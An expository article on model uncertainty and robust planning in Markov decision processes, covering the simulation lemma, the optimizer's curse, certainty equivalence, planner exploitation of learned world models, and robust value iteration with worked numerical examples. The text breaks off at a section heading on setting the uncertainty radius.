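# Model uncertainty and robust planning: how agents should act when their transition model may be wrong

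## Planning with a transition model, and the ways the model can be wrong

An agent is anything that makes a series of choices toward some end, such as a firm restocking a warehouse, a doctor treating a patient over several months, or a robot crossing a room. An agent plans by comparing courses of action before taking any of them. To do this, it needs a transition model, which gives the probability of each possible next situation, given the current situation and the action taken. Model uncertainty means that the agent's transition model may be wrong, and robust planning is the search for plans that still work well when it is. Both topics belong to decision theory and operations research, but statisticians, economists, control engineers and computer scientists have also worked on them.

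According to *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues, 2026), it is well documented that a plan's performance can deteriorate severely when its transition probabilities are incorrect. The paper lists healthcare and vehicle routing among the high-stakes applications.

### Markov decision processes

Most of the theory uses one mathematical object, the Markov decision process (MDP). Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, traces it to the operations research of the late 1940s and 1950s, where the typical problem was how to manage an inventory over time. An MDP has these parts:

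- states, the situations the agent can be in;
- actions, the choices open to it;
- rewards r(s, a, s′), the number the agent receives when action a takes it from state s to state s′;
- transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), the chance that action a in state s leads to s′.

"Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action, so the state must include everything about the past that affects what happens next. If a drug works less well each time a patient takes it, the state must include the number of earlier doses.

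A policy is a rule for choosing actions. In general, it can use the whole history of states and actions, and it can randomise. A stationary policy depends only on the current state, and if it is also deterministic, it always picks the same action in that state. History matters more when the model may be wrong, because past transitions are evidence about the model.

The agent's goal is to maximize reward over the long run, and the usual way to add up an endless stream of rewards is to discount them. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the return is the first reward, plus γ times the second, plus γ² times the third, and so on. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away is multiplied by about 0.35. Grand-Clément mentions an older interpretation, in which 1 − γ is the chance at each step that the process stops and gives no more rewards. Under that interpretation, γ = 0.9 describes a process that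 lasts ten steps on average. Since transitions are random, the return is random too, and the standard objective is its average, the expected return.

The value function of a policy gives the expected return from each starting state. For the best policy, the values satisfy the Bellman equation, which bears the name of Richard Bellman, a founder of the field:

v(s) = max over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [ r(s, a, s′) + γ v(s′) ]

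where the sum runs over all next states s′. In words, the value of a state is what the best action there brings on average, counting both the immediate reward and the discounted value of wherever the agent ends up. The equation has exactly one solution. Take two guesses at the values that differ by at most d in any state. Put each into the right-hand side, and the results differ by at most γd. Two different solutions would have to stay as far apart as they started, which is impossible when γ is below 1. Grand-Clément's "fundamental theorem of MDPs" adds that an agent which picks a maximising action in every state has an optimal policy from every starting point, so with a known model it needs neither memory nor randomness.

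P appears on the right-hand side for every state, so an error in one state's transitions changes the computed value of any state from which the agent can reach it.

### A choice between two actions

A small MDP in Grand-Clément's notes can show the effect of a wrong model. It has a start state, a good state and a bad state. From the start, action 1 leads to the good state with probability p and to the bad state otherwise. Action 2 swaps these probabilities. The good and bad states both lead straight back to the start whatever the agent does, and the only reward is 1, received on leaving the good state.

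Suppose a stationary policy reaches the good state with probability q on each trip. For action 1, q = p; for action 2, q = 1 − p. Then

v(good) = 1 + γ v(start)

v(bad) = γ v(start)

v(start) = γ [ q v(good) + (1 − q) v(bad) ] = γq + γ² v(start)

and so v(start) = γq / (1 − γ²). With γ = 0.9 this is q times 0.9/0.19, or about 4.74q.

An agent that knows p = 1 takes action 1 every time and gets 4.74, and one that knows p = 0 gets the same by always taking action 2. An agent that mistakes one case for the other gets 0, while one that tosses a fair coin at each visit to the start gets 2.37 in either case. When p is between 0 and 1, the gap between the two actions' values is smaller. At p = 0.7, action 1 is worth 3.32 and action 2 is worth 1.42, and at p = 0.5 the two are worth the same.

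### Chance inside a model and doubt about the model

An agent that knows p = 0.7 still cannot predict its next trip, but it has nothing left to learn about the odds, and the expected return already accounts for the randomness. An agent that does not know p can still learn about the odds. Engineers call the randomness aleatoric uncertainty and the lack of knowledge epistemic uncertainty. *Decision-making under uncertainty* (Badings, Simão and colleagues, 2023) illustrates both with a car. Applying the same force to the accelerator twice will not produce quite the same speed, and this uncertainty is aleatoric because it comes from many small effects that nobody can measure well enough. If all anyone knows about the car's mass is that it lies between 950 and 1,050 kg, that uncertainty is epistemic, and weighing the car will reduce it.

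The division between chance and lack of knowledge depends partly on how the modeller frames the problem. A coin flip is normally a matter of chance, but *Optimal sequential decision making with probabilistic digital twins* (2021) points out that flipping a coin with unknown bias involves both. So does an MDP with unknown transition probabilities, because its transitions are random and the agent doesn't know how likely each one is. In the car example, Badings and colleagues hold that without information on which masses are likelier, there is no logical justification for assigning them probabilities. A Bayesian would assign probabilities anyway and revise them later. The first view leads to planning with a set of possible models, and the second to planning with a probability distribution over models.

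In practice, agents usually don't know the transition probabilities exactly because their data are limited. In their survey *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024) write that the core assumption of MDPs is that these probabilities are known exactly, and that applications often cannot meet it because estimates from samples carry statistical error. An agent that tries action 1 ten times and reaches the good state seven times will estimate p at 0.7, but if p is really 0.5, seven or more successes in ten tries still occur about 17% of the time.

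An unknown transition probability may be fixed, or it may vary from step to step. Benyamine and colleagues call these cases static and resampled transitions, and give an example with a single action. A process earns 1 at each step it begins in its first state, then stays there with probability X and otherwise ends. X is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. If X is drawn once and kept, the average return at γ = 0.9 is about 2.56. If X is redrawn at every step, the average is about 1.82, which is also what a planner would compute by setting X to its mean of one half. The average is higher when X is fixed because a high value that lasts produces a long run of rewards, and redrawing X makes such runs less likely. A planner who replaces an unknown but fixed probability with its average can therefore badly misjudge a plan's value, even when the average is right.

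### Three kinds of error

An agent that is unsure of p still assumes that some fixed p exists and that there are two actions. Hansen and Marinacci (2016), in *Ambiguity Aversion and Model Misspecification*, proposed terms for some of this wider uncertainty, which Formenti (2026) restates in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*. Risk is uncertainty about outcomes given one fully specified probability model. Ambiguity is uncertainty about which model in a stated set is correct, assuming one of them is; the word usually implies that the agent has no single justified probability for each. Misspecification is the possibility that no model in the set is correct. A planning agent's model may also have no way to represent something that matters.

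The mildest error is to have the wrong probabilities within a family of models that includes the true one. Suppose a commuter believes her bus is late one morning in ten, when it is actually late one morning in four. She is right that the chance of lateness is the same every morning and independent of other mornings, so she can correct her estimate by keeping a record. Not knowing p in the two-action example is an error of this kind.

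The problem is worse when the family of models the agent considers does not contain the true one. Suppose the bus is late in runs, because roadworks last a fortnight and then stop. A longer record gives the commuter a more precise estimate of her long-run average, but no constant rate describes this pattern, so the average predicts tomorrow poorly. In the two-action example, suppose action 1 leads to the good state on odd-numbered trips and the bad state on even-numbered ones, and action 2 does the reverse. An agent that considers only fixed values of p and keeps to action 1 will see its success rate settle at one half and conclude that the two actions are equally good. Keeping to action 1 earns it 2.62 and keeping to action 2 would earn it 2.12, but taking action 1 on odd trips and action 2 on even ones would earn 4.74.

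In learning theory, realizability is the assumption that the truth is among the agent's hypotheses. Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues observe in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (2020) that formal decision theory, following the statistician Abraham Wald, has often made this assumption, and that it is often questionable. They quote the statistician George Box, who held that since every model is false somewhere, scientists should look for the errors that matter: "It is inappropriate to be concerned about mice when there are tigers abroad." They also quote David Cox, another statistician, who found it unhelpful just to repeat that all models are wrong, because models are meant to simplify. Together, these remarks suggest that nearly all models are misspecified and that the trouble comes from the particular errors that change a decision. An agent also cannot protect itself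 by doubting everything. Hansen and Marinacci warn that allowing for too large a set of possible model errors may leave little of value to say about the decision.

Formenti distinguishes the two attitudes by what the agent expects to learn. An agent that faces only ambiguity expects that enough of the right information would concentrate its beliefs on one model in its set. An agent that fears misspecification uses the same set without committing to that expectation.

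The model can also leave out a variable or action. *MDPs with Unawareness* (Halpern, Rong and Saxena, 2010) mentions an insurance buyer who is unaware of some contingencies and a newcomer to a video game who doesn't know all the moves. Being unaware of an event is different from thinking it improbable. Someone who gives a flood a probability of zero has considered floods, but a buyer who is unaware of them has no probability to revise.

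Halpern and colleagues consider unknown states a smaller problem than unknown actions, because a known action may take the agent into an unknown state, and standard learning methods can take over from there. The agent cannot discover an unknown action this way. If the example had a third action that always led to the good state, and p were 0.5, an agent unaware of that action would earn 2.37 when 4.74 was available. Checking its model's predictions about actions 1 and 2 would not reveal the loss, because they would all be correct.

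The distinction between a false family and a missing variable is less clear. In the alternating example, an agent that added "odd or even trip" to its state description would have a correct MDP again, so we can describe its original mistake as either too narrow a set of hypotheses or a variable it overlooked.

### Measures of error and loss

Two measures of the distance between probability distributions recur in the theory. The L1 distance is the sum, over all outcomes, of the absolute difference between the probabilities the two distributions assign. If the true probabilities of the good and bad states are 0.5 and 0.5 and the model assigns 0.7 and 0.3, the distance is 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4. The largest possible value is 2.

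The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or relative entropy, of a distribution P from a distribution Q is the sum over outcomes i of P(i) ln[P(i)/Q(i)]. It measures how quickly observations from P build up evidence against Q. For the same true and modelled odds it is about 0.087 per trip, so the average log-likelihood ratio favours the truth by twenty to one after around 34 trips. Swapping the two distributions changes the figure to 0.082; as Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues note, a statistical distance in their sense need not be symmetric. If a model rules out a bad state that occurs once in a hundred trips, its L1 distance from the truth is only 0.02, but the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the truth from the model is infinite, because a single observation of that state refutes the model.

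A posterior is the agent's belief after updating on evidence by Bayes' rule, which multiplies the earlier probability of each hypothesis by the probability of what happened under that hypothesis, then rescales the results to sum to 1. If the agent starts with even odds between p = 0.7 and p = 0.3, one trip by action 1 that reaches the good state raises the probability of p = 0.7 from 0.5 to 0.7, and a second such trip raises it to about 0.84.

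Regret is the return an agent loses compared with a benchmark, usually the best policy for the true model. It is only loosely related to the distance between the agent's model and the true one. If the true p is 0.55, action 1 is slightly better. An agent whose model has p = 0.95 is at an L1 distance of 0.8 from the truth, yet it takes action 1 and has no regret. An agent whose model has p = 0.45 is at a distance of 0.2, takes action 2 and loses 0.47.

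## How errors in the model turn into bad plans

An agent whose model is far from the truth may still choose the right action, as the agent that believed p = 0.95 did. The simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002 in work on exploration, uses the size of the model's error to bound how much an agent can lose. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, restate the lemma's proof and replace its bound with the tightest one possible.

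### The simulation lemma

Take an agent that knows the rewards, which lie between 0 and 1 and depend only on the current state and action. The value of any policy then lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ). Suppose that in every state and for every action, the L1 distance between the modelled and true next-state probabilities is at most ε. For a fixed policy, let V be its true value and V̂ its value according to the model. Let P and P̂ be the true and modelled probabilities of the next state when the agent follows that policy from state s. The immediate reward is the same in both cases and cancels, so

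V(s) − V̂(s) = γ Σ P(s′)V(s′) − γ Σ P̂(s′)V̂(s′)

Adding and subtracting γ Σ P̂(s′)V(s′) splits the right-hand side into two parts:

V(s) − V̂(s) = γ Σ [P(s′) − P̂(s′)] V(s′) + γ Σ P̂(s′) [V(s′) − V̂(s′)]

The first part is the effect of one wrong prediction. Both sets of probabilities add up to 1, so subtracting a constant from every V(s′) leaves this sum unchanged. If the constant is the midpoint of the possible values, 1/(2(1 − γ)), then what remains of V is at most 1/(2(1 − γ)) in size, and the first part is at most γε/(2(1 − γ)). The second part averages the misjudgements in the states that may come next, so it is at most γD, where D is the largest misjudgement in any state. Therefore D ≤ γε/(2(1 − γ)) + γD, and solving for D gives the lemma:

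D ≤ γε / (2(1 − γ)²)

With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.02, the bound is 99, which rules out almost nothing because values only run from 0 to 100. At γ = 0.9, the same ε gives a bound of 0.9, and values run from 0 to 10. The difference arises because the bound grows with the square of the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ), roughly the number of future steps that matter (*A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, 2022). Reward errors do less harm. At γ = 0.99, rewards that are each off by at most 0.01 add at most 1 to the misjudgement.

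An error of 0.02 in the transition model can make an agent's estimate of value nearly double the true value. For example, a machine earns 1 per step while it runs, and the discount factor is 0.99. In the agent's model the machine runs for ever, so it is worth 100. In fact it has a 1% chance at each step of breaking for good, after which it earns nothing. The L1 distance between the modelled and true transition probabilities is only 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. But the breakdowns lower the effective discount factor to 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801, so the true value is 1/(1 − 0.9801), or about 50.25.

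Lobel and Parr prove that no error of this size can do worse. When the rewards are right, their bound is

D ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε/2))

which comes to 49.75 here, exactly the loss in value from the unmodelled breakdowns. The older proof overshoots because it adds a fresh error of ε at every step. After 100 steps of 0.02, the accumulated L1 distance is already 2, the largest possible, and the proof goes on adding. Lobel and Parr instead track the overlap between the true and modelled distributions, meaning the probability on which they agree. At least a fraction 1 − ε/2 of the overlap survives each step, so after 100 steps at least 37% is left. For very small errors the two bounds almost coincide: at ε = 0.0002 they are 0.99 and 0.98.

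Most errors do much less harm than the worst case. In the two-action example with γ = 0.9, an agent that believes p = 0.7 when the true value is 0.5 has an L1 error of 0.4 at the start state. It overestimates the value of action 1 by 0.95, while the tight bound allows an error of up to 6.43. The overestimate is small because the model is right about the other two states, and both lead straight back to the start.

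The lemma's bound applies to a single policy, but a planner has to compare many. Lobel and Parr show that an agent that optimises in the wrong model can lose up to twice the bound, because the model may underestimate the value of the best policy and overestimate the value of the one the agent chooses. Suppose the agent must choose between two machines, and its model gives each a 1% chance of breaking per step. In fact, machine A never breaks and machine B has a 2% chance of breaking per step. Both machines are worth 50.25 in the model, so the agent has no reason to avoid B, even though B is actually worth 33.6 and A is worth 100.

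### Why the chosen plan disappoints

When an agent chooses the plan its model rates highest, that plan tends to be overrated, even if the model is as likely to underrate any given plan as to overrate it. Suppose ten actions are all worth 0, and the agent estimates each value with an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The chance that all ten estimates fall below x is Φ(x)¹⁰, where Φ(x) is the chance that a single estimate does, and the highest estimate averages about 1.54. The agent takes the action with that estimate, so on average it expects 1.54 but gets 0. The average excess is 0.56 with two actions and 2.51 with a hundred, so it grows as the agent compares more actions. Decision analysts call this effect the optimizer's curse.

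The overestimate accumulates over many steps. If the agent faces the same ten actions at every step and never revises its estimates, with a discount factor of γ = 0.9 it expects a return of 15.4 when the true expected return is 0.

So far the agent has overestimated the value of its choice but lost nothing by it, since all the actions were equally good. It loses value when it knows some actions better than others, because picking the highest estimate draws it toward the actions it knows least about. Suppose one action is worth 1 and the agent knows this exactly, while nine others are worth 0 and their estimates have the same standard normal errors as before. About 79% of the time, at least one of the nine will look better than 1, and the agent will choose an action worth 0.

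*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) examines how often a wrong model can mislead a planner. It calls two transition models exploitable, for a given reward function and set of policies, if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. In the two-action example, the models p = 0.95 and p = 0.55 are not exploitable, because policies that take action 1 more often are better under both, but p = 0.45 and p = 0.55 are exploitable.

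The paper proves that, on large sets of policies, a model that wrongly assigns equal value to two policies will essentially always reverse the ranking of some other pair, unless it gives every policy the same value. The proof looks at small changes to a randomised policy. If some small change raises the policy's value under one model and lowers it under the other, the two models reverse a ranking. If no such change exists, they rank all the policies identically.

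This result is weaker than it may sound, because the reversed pair may be two poor policies that no planner would choose, or two policies that differ negligibly. The paper then defines a relaxed form of exploitation and uses Lobel and Parr's bound to derive a safe horizon within which a planner can avoid it.

### When ignoring the uncertainty costs little

Despite these examples, certainty equivalence, which means planning as if the nominal model were exactly true, works very well in one important class of problems, linear-quadratic control. The state is a list of numbers x, and the agent chooses a control u, such as a force. The next state is Ax + Bu plus random noise, where A and B are fixed matrices. The cost at each step is quadratic in x and u, and the agent tries to minimize the average cost. If the agent observes x directly, the best policy is linear, u = Kx, and the agent can compute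 the matrix K from A, B and the costs.

Mania, Tu and Recht (2019), in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, proved that if the estimates of A and B are within ε of the truth and ε is small enough, the extra cost of certainty equivalence is at most a constant times ε². In an example where the state x is a single number, the next state is ax + u plus noise of variance 1, the cost per step is x² + u², and the true a is 1. The best policy is u = −0.618x, with an average cost of 1.618. An agent that estimates a at 1.1 will use u = −0.703x, which has an average cost of 1.639, or 0.021 more than the best policy. An agent that estimates a at 1.2 will use u = −0.794x, which has an average cost of 1.702, or 0.084 more than the best policy, so doubling the error makes the extra cost about four times as large.

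The dependence on ε² follows in two steps. Mania and colleagues first show that a small error in A and B changes the policy K by an amount at most proportional to ε. The extra cost is then proportional to the square of the error in K, because cost as a function of K is flat at its minimum. This flatness doesn't help an agent choosing between two separate actions. In the two-action example, if the true p is slightly above one half and the estimate is slightly below it, the agent chooses the wrong action, and its loss is proportional to the distance of p from one half.

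The estimation error ε usually shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of observations. The bound on the loss from certainty equivalence is proportional to ε², so it shrinks in proportion to 1/N. Mania and colleagues compare this with the bound for a controller that Dean and colleagues designed to withstand errors in the model. That bound is proportional to ε, so a hundred times as much data makes it ten times smaller, while the bound for certainty equivalence becomes a hundred times smaller.

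Certainty equivalence loses its advantage when the error is large. An agent that estimates a at 1 will use u = −0.618x. If the true a is 1.7, the state grows by about 8% per step under that policy, and the cost grows without limit. Mania and colleagues stress that certainty equivalence needs a much smaller ε than the robust controller to guarantee stability, and conclude that robustness matters at moderate levels of uncertainty. *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion. It also studies domain randomization, which picks the controller with the best average performance over a distribution of possible parameters. With a suitable distribution, that controller's excess cost eventually falls as fast as that of certainty equivalence. With little data, robust control does better than either, since it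 can stabilise a system that the agent knows only roughly.

### Doyle's counterexample

An agent's tolerance for model error seems to change when it cannot observe the state directly. In the linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) problem, the agent receives only noisy measurements. The optimal controller estimates the state with a Kalman filter, which combines the model's prediction with each new measurement, and then applies the linear policy to the estimate. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed that no model error, however small, is guaranteed to leave every such controller stable.

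His counterexample has two state variables, one control and one noisy measurement. The model is right in every respect except that the control acts on the system with m times its modelled strength. A worked version in *no gain margins lqg* (2017) shows that the system can be stable only if

1 + (1 − m)df > 0

Here d is how strongly the filter responds to measurements, and f is how strongly the controller responds to the estimated state. The designer can make d as large as she likes by assuming more noise in the system, and f by penalising deviations of the state more heavily. With d = f = 10,000, the system becomes unstable once m exceeds 1 by more than one part in a hundred million. In the post's example, the system is unstable at m = 1.000001 but stable at m = 0.999999. If the agent could observe the state directly, the same f would keep the system stable for every m above 0.0004.

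Mania and colleagues also prove their quadratic bound for LQG problems, so their result and Doyle's cover the same kind of controller. The two are compatible because Doyle showed only that no single margin of error is safe for all LQG systems. Mania and colleagues show that each system has its own margin, which depends on the system's properties and within which the loss is quadratic in the error. In Doyle's family of examples, the margin is always positive but shrinks toward zero as d and f grow. Reaching d = f = 10,000 takes a state penalty about a hundred million times the control penalty, and system noise about a hundred million times as strong as the measurement noise, so few designers will meet a case this extreme. A designer who wants to rely on certainty equivalence still has to check the margin of her own system.

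### Planners that exploit learned models

In linear-quadratic control, the agent knows the form of the dynamics and estimates a few matrices. In much recent work in robotics and reinforcement learning, researchers instead train a neural network to predict the results of actions, then search for plans that the network predicts will turn out well. The search may find plans that look good only because the network's predictions are wrong, a problem known as model exploitation.

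*A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) measured how often this happens in three published world models, DINO-WM, LeWM and JEPA-WM. These networks turn camera images into lists of numbers and predict how the numbers will change. Most of the tests used the cross-entropy method as the planner. It samples 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 whose predicted final states are closest to an image of the goal, draws new sequences that resemble them, and repeats this 30 times. Tian and colleagues ran the planner's current plan in a simulator after each round to see what further search did to plans that already worked.

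On Wall, a task in which the agent must move through a door between two rooms, 56% of the plans succeeded after 11 rounds, 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, while the predicted cost kept falling. The planner's final plan failed on 52% of the problems it had solved at some point in the 30 rounds. Wherever the researchers could compare a plan that worked with the later one that failed, the failing plan had the lower predicted cost. We would expect this from the optimizer's curse, since a longer search finds more plans whose cost the model underestimates.

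The size of the effect varied widely. On Cube, where a robot arm moves a block, success fell only from 68% to 64%. Across thirteen combinations of model, task and planner, seven lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved, and the other six lost at most 8%, including two that lost none. In these tests, the planner searched once and the simulator carried out the whole plan. An agent that replans as it goes can correct some of its mistakes, and most benchmarks measure success with replanning.

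Restricting the planner to actions within the range of the training data reduced the loss on Wall from 52% to 37%, so extreme actions caused some of the loss there. On Cube the loss stayed at 16%, because the planner was combining ordinary actions into sequences that the model predicted wrongly.

### Pessimism where data are thin

An agent that keeps acting in the world can try a plan and find out that it was overrated, and the theory of Bayesian exploration addresses when trying it is worthwhile. In offline reinforcement learning, however, the agent has only a fixed set of recorded transitions. Rigter (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, explains that if the agent simply trains a model on these records and optimises a policy inside it, the policy learns to exploit regions that the data do not cover. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement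 Learning* gives a second version of the simulation lemma, which shows that a low average error on the records is not enough, because the bound depends both on that error and on how far the new policy departs from the one that produced the data.

The usual remedy is to make the agent pessimistic about what it has not seen. The derivation of the simulation lemma suggests a penalty for doing this. A single wrong prediction changes the estimated future value by at most γε(s, a)/(2(1 − γ)), where ε(s, a) is the L1 error for that state and action. If the planner subtracts this amount from the reward for every state and action, no policy's value in the model can exceed its true value. In practice the agent does not know ε(s, a). MOPO (2020) trains several networks on the same data, estimates the error from their uncertainty, and subtracts a proportional penalty from the reward. MOReL (2020) ends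 the simulated run with a low reward wherever the networks' predictions differ too much.

Rigter's algorithm, RAMBO, changes the model rather than the rewards. It trains the model to make pessimistic predictions for actions outside the data, while the policy learns to do well despite them. This is a form of max-min planning, which Nilim and El Ghaoui had earlier applied to MDPs in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*.

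Pessimism helps an agent avoid bad actions, but it can also make the agent reject good ones. In the earlier choice between one known action and nine uncertain ones, subtracting one standard deviation from each uncertain estimate reduces the chance of picking a worthless action from 79% to 19%. But if one of the nine is really worth 2, the same penalty reduces the chance that its estimate beats the known action from 84% to 50%.

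Pessimism of this kind also depends on the agent recognising where its model is unreliable. If the training data omit a variable, networks trained on them may all make the same wrong prediction, and the agent may miss the error because they agree. Tian and colleagues tested whether various scores could be used to distinguish failing plans from successful ones, including the predicted cost and the distance between the predicted final state and the training data. No score ranked a failing plan as more likely to fail than a successful one more than 63% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The planner had already selected plans with predicted outcomes that looked successful, so the predictions for bad plans looked as ordinary as those for good ones.

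Their repair checks whether a plan's actions are consistent with the states the model predicts. They trained a small second network on real transitions to infer the actions taken between two successive states. The world models predict one state for every five actions, and many different sequences of five connect the same two states, so the network infers only the sum of the five. The planner adds a penalty when the sum of the planned actions differs from the sum inferred from the predicted states. On Wall, this raised the final plan's success rate from 39% to 76% and added at most 3.1% to planning time. On Cube with replanning, the success rate rose from 70% to 81%.

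Errors in the training data caused part of the trouble on Wall. Some recorded positions didn't match the camera images, and the failing plans exploited the mismatch. When Tian and colleagues retrained the model on corrected positions, it reached 82%, slightly higher than the faulty model reached with the check.

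## Planning for the worst model in a set

A robust planner works with a whole set of transition models instead of a single estimate. It judges each policy by the lowest expected return the policy has under any model in the set, which is the policy's robust value, and chooses the policy whose robust value is highest:

V(s) = max over policies π of min over models P in U of E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

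Here U is the uncertainty set, r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and E is the expectation when the agent starts in state s, follows π and moves between states according to P.

Suppose an agent must buy one of two machines, A or B. Each earns 1 per step until it breaks for good, and the discount factor is 0.99. The agent estimates that A breaks with probability 1% per step and is confident that the true rate lies between 0.8% and 1.2%. It estimates 0.8% for B, but it has tested B less and is confident only that the rate lies between 0 and 2%. At the estimated rates, A is worth 50.25 and B is worth 55.80, so a planner that uses certainty equivalence picks B. At their worst rates, A is worth 45.70 and B is worth 33.56, so a robust planner picks A. If the estimates are right, the robust planner's choice is worth 5.55 less than B.

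### Rectangular sets

J. K. Satia and Roy Lave studied this objective in *Markov decision processes with uncertain transition probabilities* (1973), using linear inequalities to describe the possible models. In *Robust dynamic programming* (2002), Iyengar points out that this early work did not explain where the inequalities should come from, and that Satia and Lave did not prove that their procedure for evaluating a policy converges. Iyengar's paper and Nilim and El Ghaoui's *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (2005) both build the uncertainty sets from statistical data and solve the problem with a variant of dynamic programming, which works out present values from future ones. Iyengar credits Nilim and El Ghaoui with introducing these sets, but argues that their first report overlooked the condition that makes the method valid.

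That condition is rectangularity, a term Iyengar takes from the economists Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider. An uncertainty set is (s,a)-rectangular if each state s and action a has its own set U(s, a) of next-state distributions, and choosing any one distribution from each set gives a possible model. Suilen, Badings and colleagues illustrate this with two actions that lead to the same state with probabilities x and y. The set is rectangular if x and y can each take any value from 0.1 to 0.9, but not if y must be twice x, because choosing x then determines y. Planners can also use sets that link actions within a state (s-rectangular sets) or link different states, but the computation is harder.

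### The robust Bellman equation

With a rectangular set, the worst-case problem splits into a small problem for each state and action:

v(s) = max over actions a of min over p in U(s, a) of Σ p(s′) × [ r(s, a, s′) + γ v(s′) ]

This robust Bellman equation differs from the ordinary one only in the minimum over p. The minimum can be taken one step at a time because the choice of p at one step does not restrict the choice at any later step. The worst total return therefore combines the worst distribution now with the worst continuation from each next state, and v(s′) is the value of that continuation.

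Like the ordinary equation, this one has exactly one solution, because applying its right-hand side to any two guesses also shrinks the gap between them to at most γ times its size. Only the minimum needs a new argument. If the guesses v and w differ by at most d in any state, then under the distribution in U(s, a) that is worst for w, the result for v is at most γd higher than the result for w. The minimum for v is no higher than its result under that distribution, so it is at most γd above the minimum for w. Swapping the guesses gives the same limit in the other direction. This operation is therefore a contraction, and repeating it from any starting guess leads to the unique solution.

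Robust value iteration does exactly this:

1. Start with any guess, such as v(s) = 0 in every state.
2. For each state and action, find the distribution in U(s, a) that makes the expected value of r + γv lowest, and record that lowest value.
3. In each state, take the largest of the recorded values as the new v(s).
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no state's value changes by more than a small amount δ. The values are then within γδ/(1 − γ) of the solution.
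5. In each state, choose the action with the largest recorded value.

For machine A, the worst distribution is always the one with a 1.2% chance of breaking, because a running machine is worth more than a broken one. The first three rounds give values of 1, 1.98 and 2.93, and after about 380 rounds the value is within 0.01 of 45.70.

### A game against nature

Suilen, Badings and colleagues describe robust planning as a game between the agent and an imaginary opponent called nature. The agent takes an action, and nature then picks the next-state distribution from U(s, a) that minimizes the agent's return.

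The agent in this game does not need memory, because the distributions nature can choose from depend only on the current state and action. It does not need to randomise either, because nature picks a distribution for each action separately. If one action guarantees 4 and another guarantees 6, tossing a coin between them guarantees 5, so the agent does better to take the second action. The argument against randomising fails when one unknown quantity affects several actions. In the earlier example with a good and a bad state, p determined the odds for both actions, and a coin toss earned the same return whatever p was.

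Nilim and El Ghaoui proved that the value of the game does not depend on the order of play. To see why, let P* be the model that uses, for every state and action, the distribution that is worst for the robust values v. The robust Bellman equation then becomes the ordinary Bellman equation for P*. So v is also the best return any policy can achieve when P* is the true model, and the agent would gain nothing if nature announced P* in advance.

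The existence of P* also limits what an agent can gain by learning. In Iyengar's basic model, nature may pick a new distribution every time the agent returns to the same state and action. Often it is more realistic to treat the transition probabilities as unknown but fixed. Iyengar proves that a stationary policy has the same robust value in both cases, but adds that stationary policies are no longer optimal for the agent when the probabilities are fixed. An agent that learns can earn more under milder models, because it can stop guarding against dangers that its experience has ruled out. Learning cannot improve the guarantee, since P* is itself a fixed model and no policy earns more than v under it.

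### Finding the worst distribution

Step 2 of value iteration contains an optimisation problem whose difficulty depends on the shape of U(s, a). A common choice for U(s, a) is the set of all distributions within some distance ρ, the radius, of the estimate q. In the examples below, the value of a next state means everything the agent gets by landing there, r + γv.

With an L1 radius of ρ, nature can move a total probability of ρ/2, because the distance counts moved probability twice, once at the state it leaves and once at the state it reaches. Nature does the most damage by moving probability from the most valuable next state to the least valuable. Suppose three next states have estimated probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and values of 10, 5 and 0. The expected value is 5 + 1.5 + 0 = 6.5. With a radius of 0.2, nature moves 0.1 from the best state to the worst, so the probabilities become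 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 and the expected value falls to 5.5. With a radius of 1.2, nature moves 0.6, taking all 0.5 from the best state and 0.1 from the middle one, and the expected value falls to 1. To find the worst case, a computer only has to sort the next states by value and move probability in that order.

With an L1 set of radius ρ, the worst model lowers the expected value of the next state by ρ/2 times the difference between the highest and lowest values, as long as the best next state has probability at least ρ/2. Robust planning with L1 sets therefore has an effect like the penalties in offline reinforcement learning, except that this penalty shrinks when the possible next states have similar values, because errors in the probabilities then matter little.

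With the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, U(s, a) contains every p whose divergence from q is at most ρ. To find the worst p, put a price λ on each unit of divergence, add the cost to the expected value and set the derivatives to zero. The result is that p(s′) is proportional to q(s′) exp(−v(s′)/λ), so nature scales down each next state's probability more the more valuable the state is. Substituting this back leaves a problem with one variable, known as the dual:

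min over p of Σ p(s′)v(s′) = max over λ > 0 of { −λρ − λ ln Σ q(s′) exp(−v(s′)/λ) }

The expression in braces is a concave function of λ, so bisection can find its maximum by repeatedly halving an interval that contains it. For the same three next states and a radius of 0.032, the maximum is at λ = 16. The sum inside the logarithm is 0.268 + 0.219 + 0.200 = 0.687, its logarithm is −0.375, and the robust value is −0.51 + 6.00 = 5.49. The worst probabilities are about 0.39, 0.32 and 0.29.

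The choice of distance matters most for next states the agent has never seen. Since the worst p is proportional to q, this KL set assigns zero probability to any next state that has zero probability in the estimate. If a machine never broke down during testing, no model in the set includes breakdowns, however large the radius. An L1 set does include such models. So does the likelihood set that Nilim and El Ghaoui propose, which swaps p and q in the divergence and contains every model that makes the observed data sufficiently likely. With a radius of 0.02, the likelihood set allows this machine a breakdown rate of up to 1.98%.

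### Setting the radius from data

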